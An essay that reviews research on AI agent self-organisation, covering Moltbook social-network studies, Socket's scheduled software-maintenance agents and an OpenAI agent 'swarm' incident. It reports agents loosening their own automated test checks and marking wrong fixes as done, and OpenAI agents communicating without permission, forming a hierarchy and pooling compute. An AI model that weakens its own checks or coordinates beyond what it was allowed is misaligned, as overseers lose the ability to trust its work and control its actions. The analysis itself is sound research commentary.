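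The researchers looked for roles by describing each agent with five measures of its position in the network of replies and mentions, such as how many replies it received and whether it linked otherwise separate groups. A program then sorted similar agents into six clusters. One cluster, made up of barely active agents, contained 93.5% of the population. Another 4.9% were active contributors, and 1.5% connected different parts of the network. The other three clusters contained 78 agents in total.

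These clusters are weak evidence of a division of labour, because they mainly reflect how active the agents were. If some agents woke more often than others and all commented at random, a program would still find a busy core and a quiet periphery. Yee and Koh also conclude that an agent's position in the network strongly predicts its role, but they used position to define the clusters.

To measure how information spread, they looked for sequences of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents, and found 10,323 such cascades. Large cascades were rare, but not extremely rare. Above a minimum size of 104, a cascade of a given size was about six times as common as one twice as large. Almost all of the 10,323 cascades were repeated phrases, while 317 concerned skills and six concerned behaviour.

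On Yee and Koh's fitted curve, the probability that an agent adopts a phrase rises from about 1% after one exposure to 9% after ten and 22% after twenty. They describe this as diminishing returns, although the gains start to shrink only after about a dozen exposures. Their analysis of how soon agents adopt a phrase seems to contradict the curve, since each further exposure is linked to a 47% lower rate of adoption. This may be because the agents most inclined to use a phrase do so early, so the agents still accumulating exposures are the reluctant ones.

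These phrases also probably did not all spread from agent to agent. Two agents running on the same model, with the same file of suggested topics, will often use the same few words without having read each other's posts.

To study cooperation, Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical discussions for those that had at least three agents and five comments and lasted at least 30 minutes, and found 164. They scored each from 0 to 1, and 11 reached 0.5, their threshold for success. On average, the 164 discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities.

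This is weaker evidence against cooperation than it looks, because the score is a poor measure of problem-solving. Code, tests and valid syntax account for 70% of it, so a discussion that correctly explains a bug in words can score at most 0.3 and counts as a failure. Yee and Koh also acknowledge that groups may have gathered around harder problems. The successful discussions had more participants on average (21.0 against 9.4), though this may be because discussions that are going well attract more agents.

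### Do the agents influence one another?

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) examined over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook. As on human sites, a few agents and posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time, but the relationship between upvotes and the size of discussions was different. Unequal activity and the way a site displays posts could produce similar patterns, so these findings do not show that agents change one another's behaviour.

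Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence more directly by checking whether an agent's next posts moved closer in meaning to its earlier posts that had received the most votes. Any shift was no greater than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting had no visible effect either, as an agent's later posts came no closer to a post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

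No lasting leaders appeared, and the most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions about who was influential, the agents did not agree and relied on invented references. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* concludes that a large population and frequent interaction are not enough to make agents adapt to one another.

This is good evidence against a strong pull towards popular topics. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of influence, since an agent that learns a useful fact from a comment may keep writing about the same subjects. The result is also disputed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted their posts towards content that received upvotes.

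*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for 100 days and found that communities can become distinctive through which agents join and stay, without any agent changing. Across 42 selected communities, the average difference in vocabulary rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical word use. Yet agents that stayed for at least 10 of the 18 calendar weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts resembled the community they joined more than a randomly chosen one, with similarity scores of 0.47 and 0.34. Agents that fitted in also remained active slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

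A chess club's conversations can become more focused on chess because less interested members leave, without anyone being persuaded of anything. On Moltbook, an agent's owner may also influence which community it joins, since an agent told to follow cryptocurrency will probably post in a cryptocurrency community. Li, Han and colleagues found that agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted in, but the profiles are not the agents' full instructions, which remain private.

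The communities may also be less distinctive than this suggests. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that Moltbook's communities differed less from one another in content than Reddit's did, and that the link between a community's identity and its content weakened over time. The choice of communities may explain part of the disagreement. Results varied even among the 42 communities in the other study, where only 12 became significantly more uniform internally and eight became significantly less so.

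### The people behind the posts

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to claim consciousness, invent a religion about crustaceans and declare hostility to humanity. Ning Li investigated whether people had prompted this behaviour by looking at the times at which agents posted. An agent that follows its timer should post at regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post now disturbs the rhythm. Li's measure is

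*c* = *s* / *m*

where *m* is the average gap between an agent's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Li classed agents with a *c* below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second.

None of the six famous types of content began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of them, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from wording in the site's instructions. Hostile posts fell to about a seventh of their former share after a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents.

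The classification is less reliable than these figures suggest, because an agent can post irregularly without human help. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would have a *c* of about 0.71, too high to count as autonomous. One that posted every four hours for two weeks, except for a 48-hour gap around the shutdown, would have a *c* of about 1.1 and count as human-influenced unless the gap were excluded. Li's explanation of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Li says irregular agents returned first because people were operating them, but attributes a high share of regular agents in the following days to those agents resuming before the human operators did.

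Other evidence of interference does not depend on this method. For a time, a security flaw let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in one of Li's datasets, nearly all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. The famous episodes are therefore poor evidence of self-organisation, even if some of them involved no human prompting.

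### Order without contact

Even without human interference, observation alone would leave the cause of most patterns on Moltbook uncertain. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that nobody controls which agents are in the population, what instructions and goals they have, or what they see. An archive therefore has no control group to show what the same agents would have written without contact with each other.

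Agents running on the same model may produce the same unusual sentence because they share training, so matching text is weaker evidence of copying than it would be among people. An update to a popular model could also change many agents' style at once, which might look like a fashion spreading through the site. The archive doesn't record which model each agent uses, so researchers cannot easily separate these causes from copying.

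A better test would give copies of the same agents the same instructions, then have half of them read the real site and the other half read posts by agents on an unconnected copy. If only the first half picked up a new phrase from the real site, contact would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to know what the agents can remember, because an agent that forgets its votes and conversations before it next runs cannot learn from them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* says the agents have memory, while *Attraction, Not Adaptation* says they do not appear to have an explicit memory of their own past.

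### Scheduled agents in working software

A group of agents maintaining software has a clearer purpose, and people can check some of its results. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, studied two such groups at the company Socket. They propose that a group needs only two things to coordinate: agents that start on a schedule with standing objectives, and a shared board where they record problems, changes and test results. Each agent reads the board, does one limited task and stops. The next agent continues from the traces it left, which is a form of stigmergy.

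Jiang and Lysenko also wrote a 1,400-word prompt meant to set up the whole arrangement after one round of questions to a person, but they have not yet tested it. People built both groups in the study by hand.

The operators of the first group introduced about 30 agents over 11 days, and the agents coordinated through GitHub. During the 15-day study, accepted changes per day rose from 2.2 to about 35. Agents reported 95% of the 704 new problems, and the group marked 450 problems as fixed. At least 25 of those fixes were wrong, and seven of these reached users unrepaired. On one sampled day, the agents cost $17 per accepted change, excluding automatic testing.

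The sixteenfold increase is impressive, but accepted changes are an unreliable measure of progress when agents find most of their own work, because a group could keep itself busy by reporting trivial problems. The agents also wrote 40 of 58 changes to the automatic testing process, seven of which loosened the checks. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate gaming. They propose counting only lasting improvements that reach users, and using an evaluation that the agents cannot edit. By their strictest count so far, at most 418 of the 450 fixes qualify.

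The second group worked through a shared database for 17 days, with a scout, a fixer, a verifier, a judge and a recovery agent. It resolved 21 of 134 types of defect at $41 each, and people amended seven of the fixes.

People assigned most of the structure in both groups. They set the objectives and the schedules or work loops, and in the first group a human maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. A second person approved nearly all of that group's accepted changes, though one reviewer approved 502 without requesting any revisions. The agents decided which problems to report and how to fix them, so the list of work came from their own activity. They had more freedom than MetaGPT's agents, but their roles did not form through interaction.

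The study does not compare either group with a single agent. The scheduled agents remember nothing between runs except what is on the board, so one agent that ran just as often and rotated through the same objectives might do just as well. Jiang and Lysenko plan to compare specialists with generalists at equal cost.

### The OpenAI "swarm"

In autumn 2026, the press described a group of OpenAI agents as a rogue "swarm" after a security incident in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately communicated without permission, divided work among themselves and pooled their findings, but also interfered with one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the group had about 1,200 agents and a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs.

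This is the clearest sign of self-organisation outside the laboratory, because the designers had not intended the agents to form a group. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that "tribe" is a better word than "swarm", since the agents developed shared rules and institutions. However, the jobs that the leading agent handed out still count as assigned structure. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began as a carry-over from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

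OpenAI says that the agents got much further by collaborating than one of them might have alone. They had also pooled the computing power of many separate runs, so the incident cannot show whether a group is more capable than a single agent with the same resources.

### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

In the voting and naming games, agents readily followed a majority or settled on a shared word, but on Moltbook, votes and conversations seemed to have little effect on what agents wrote. The games may exaggerate how much agents influence each other, because each agent sees the others' choices and must immediately pick one of two options. A Moltbook agent sees a stream of unrelated posts, has a personality to maintain and gains little by agreeing. The laboratory results on group size therefore do not predict whether a site with 100,000 agents will reach a consensus.

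Moltbook's agents also remained more varied than Qian's economic agents. Owners on Moltbook give their agents different models and instructions, which may keep the agents different from one another, as personas did in Riedl's game.

The field evidence agrees better with experiments in which agents share work. Socket's first group coordinated through records of work, much as SwarmWorld's agents learned from one another's artefacts. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, talked a lot but rarely back and forth. In Li's network of comments, only about 1% of the links ran in both directions, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. A shared task with lasting results may therefore matter more for coordination than the number of agents or messages, but these groups also differed in their models, memory and instructions.
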